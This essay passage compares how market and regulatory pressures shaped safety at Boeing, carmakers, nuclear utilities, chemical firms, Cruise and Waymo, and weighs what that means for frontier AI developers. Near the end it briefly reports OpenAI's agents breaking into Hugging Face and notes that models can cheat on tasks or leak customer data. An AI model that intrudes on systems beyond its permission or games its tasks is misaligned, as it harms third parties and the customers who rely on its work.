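Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken safety even in this industry. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. In spring 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft, but it decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

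Boeing's redesigned 737, the 737 MAX, had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing engineers questioned the reliance on one sensor and the company dismissed their concerns or handled them inadequately. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes a congressman who said managers had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms to keep the project on schedule.

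Customers also made the problem worse. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training proved necessary. Boeing therefore had a reason to play down how much MCAS changed the aircraft. The airlines were expert buyers, unlike ordinary passengers, but they still asked for something that made the aircraft less safe.

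Competition was only one cause. An analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and the redesign about $3 billion. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded the extra $7 billion. But a new aircraft would have taken much longer, and Boeing's largest customers were about to leave. Current and former employees also blamed a shift in priorities from engineering to profit after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and it approved the aircraft.

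Investors barely reacted to the first crash. Boeing's share price was $383 three weeks before it and $440 just before the second. After the second crash, the company lost almost $27 billion in market value in two days, according to Fortune (2019), and regulators around the world soon grounded the aircraft. The crisis eventually cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, far more than the redesign had saved. A company with perfect foresight would have taken more care out of self-interest, but Boeing underestimated the risk.

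After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, passengers may have mattered less than regulators. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (Zhang, 2020) found no significant sign that travellers avoided the aircraft on two North American routes. However, Garuda Indonesia said it was cancelling 49 of the planes, worth about $5 billion, because passengers were asking about them, according to Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model*.

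Airlines also had few alternatives. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Bank of America expected the duopoly with Airbus to help protect Boeing. Two close rivals can compete hard enough to cut corners while their customers have little power to punish them. AI customers have more than two developers to choose from and can switch more easily.

### Seat belts and the claim that safety doesn't sell

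In 1956, Ford ran an advertising campaign about safety and offered seat belts for $9. Chevrolet sold more cars that year, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", referring to the executive behind the campaign. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) contrasts Ford with Volvo, which made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let its competitors copy it, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

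Neither story is strong evidence. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign, so Ford may have trailed for reasons other than safety. Accounts of how many Ford buyers ordered belts range from 2% to about 14%. Volvo's reputation for safety attracted customers, but the company remained fairly small, and a small group of cautious buyers can support one careful firm without changing how the others behave. Arbel, who wants the government to reward AI developers for safety, cites Volvo's claim that seat belts have saved over a million lives. Most of those people must have been in other companies' cars, so Volvo earned nothing for saving them.

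American law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about 14% of drivers made the small effort to wear them. Use eventually rose to about 90% after states began requiring people to wear them.

Car safety began to sell better later. Lee Iacocca opposed airbags as president of Ford in the 1970s, but he advertised them as head of Chrysler around 1990. By then, the government was publishing crash-test ratings that buyers could compare, and new rules were pushing carmakers toward airbags anyway. It is hard to say how much demand or regulation would have achieved alone.

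Buyers' demand for safety can put others in danger. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), the economist Michelle White estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people. A family that buys a heavy car to protect itself increases the risk to cyclists, pedestrians and people in smaller cars.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

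Nuclear power has the best-known example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspectorate mentioned in OpenAI's 2019 companion piece. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO showed the grades at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, embarrassing those whose plants were badly run. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

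Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. The two organisations reinforced each other. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect, but after the closure it was able to press the company's board to act, and senior executives left.

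INPO also had limits. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost entirely through part of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed in time, and the owner had put production ahead of inspection.

From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their nuclear reactors to companies that had stronger commercial incentives because they had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, and finds that safety improved after the sales and the reactors produced more electricity. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, so its owner has a direct reason to prevent many of the faults that could lead to an accident.

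After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members, starting in 1988, promised to follow common codes for safety and pollution, but for many years no outsider checked whether they did. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join, perhaps to improve their image.

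Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, but their accidents fell by 69%. The accident figure is surprisingly large and depends on how the researchers corrected for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. If accidents did fall, members reduced the failures that were visible and expensive for them while increasing pollution, whose harm was spread thinly over other people.

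INPO therefore had several advantages over Responsible Care. It inspected its members, it had the backing of an agency that could close their plants, and its members knew that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. They also had little reason to fear competition from one another, because each utility sold electricity in its own area at regulated prices. Chemical companies did compete with one another. They were also more numerous and made very different products, so the public was less likely to blame them all for one accident.

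### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars offer a more recent test, in which two companies developed AI for the same streets. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't make it clear to regulators that the car had dragged her. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere.

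The company's chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The two largest federal penalties totaled only $2 million, so losing permission to operate mattered far more than the fines. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the expense of expanding, and the accident may only have hastened its decision.

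Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept growing, from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to more than 400,000 by February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. A study by Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. However, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses.

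The comparison between Cruise and Waymo fits the view that markets reward safety, although the consequences for Cruise came mostly from a regulator. Cruise's passengers were unharmed, and riders didn't abandon the company before California intervened. A column in Communications of the ACM had warned that a rush to be first could hurt the public and set back the whole field of autonomous driving, but the accident mainly set back Cruise. Regulators could tell the two companies apart partly because federal rules required both to report their crashes, so Waymo benefited from its better record instead of suffering for Cruise's mistake.

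### How frontier AI compares

Four conditions recur in the industries where markets rewarded safety. The table gives a rough judgment of each industry at the time of the events described.

| | Harm easy to see and trace | Buyers among the victims | Regulator can stop a firm | One accident hurts every firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
| Cars in the 1950s | Partly | Yes | No | No |
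| Nuclear power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chemicals | Accidents more than pollution | Rarely | Partly | Somewhat |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little so far |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Not yet clear |

Some AI harms are easy to trace. Investigators established within weeks how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a chatbot's logs record what it told a user. But criminals rarely reveal which model they used, and a failure inside a developer's own systems is much easier to hide than a plane crash. Developers also lack a shared reporting system like aviation's, which lets companies learn from near misses reported by each other's staff.

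AI customers are harmed when a model cheats on a task or leaks their data, but usually not when it helps a stranger commit a crime. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, including customers, but one customer's choice of model hardly changes its probability. By contrast, an airline passenger who avoids a dangerous airline gets the full benefit of that decision, and the pilots also want to land safely.

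Frontier AI differs most from these industries in regulation. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and California could take Cruise off the road. No US agency has general authority to withdraw an unsafe AI model, although Anthropic has proposed one. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. The 737 MAX also shows that formal authority isn't enough if the regulator depends on the company's staff to judge the product. An AI regulator would have the same problem if only developers understood their models.

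It is unclear whether AI developers will suffer for one another's accidents. Anthropic warned its investors that they might, but its revenue and OpenAI's both grew quickly after the Hugging Face breach. If one developer's accident doesn't hurt the others, they have less reason to inspect one another than the nuclear utilities had. Several developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members. Developers are few enough to run a body like the utilities' INPO, but they compete for the same customers, so each would have more to lose than a utility did by letting inspectors from its rivals see how it works.

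The comparison between AI and other industries is weakest for the largest risks. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time. That method only works if society survives an accident and can prevent the next one.
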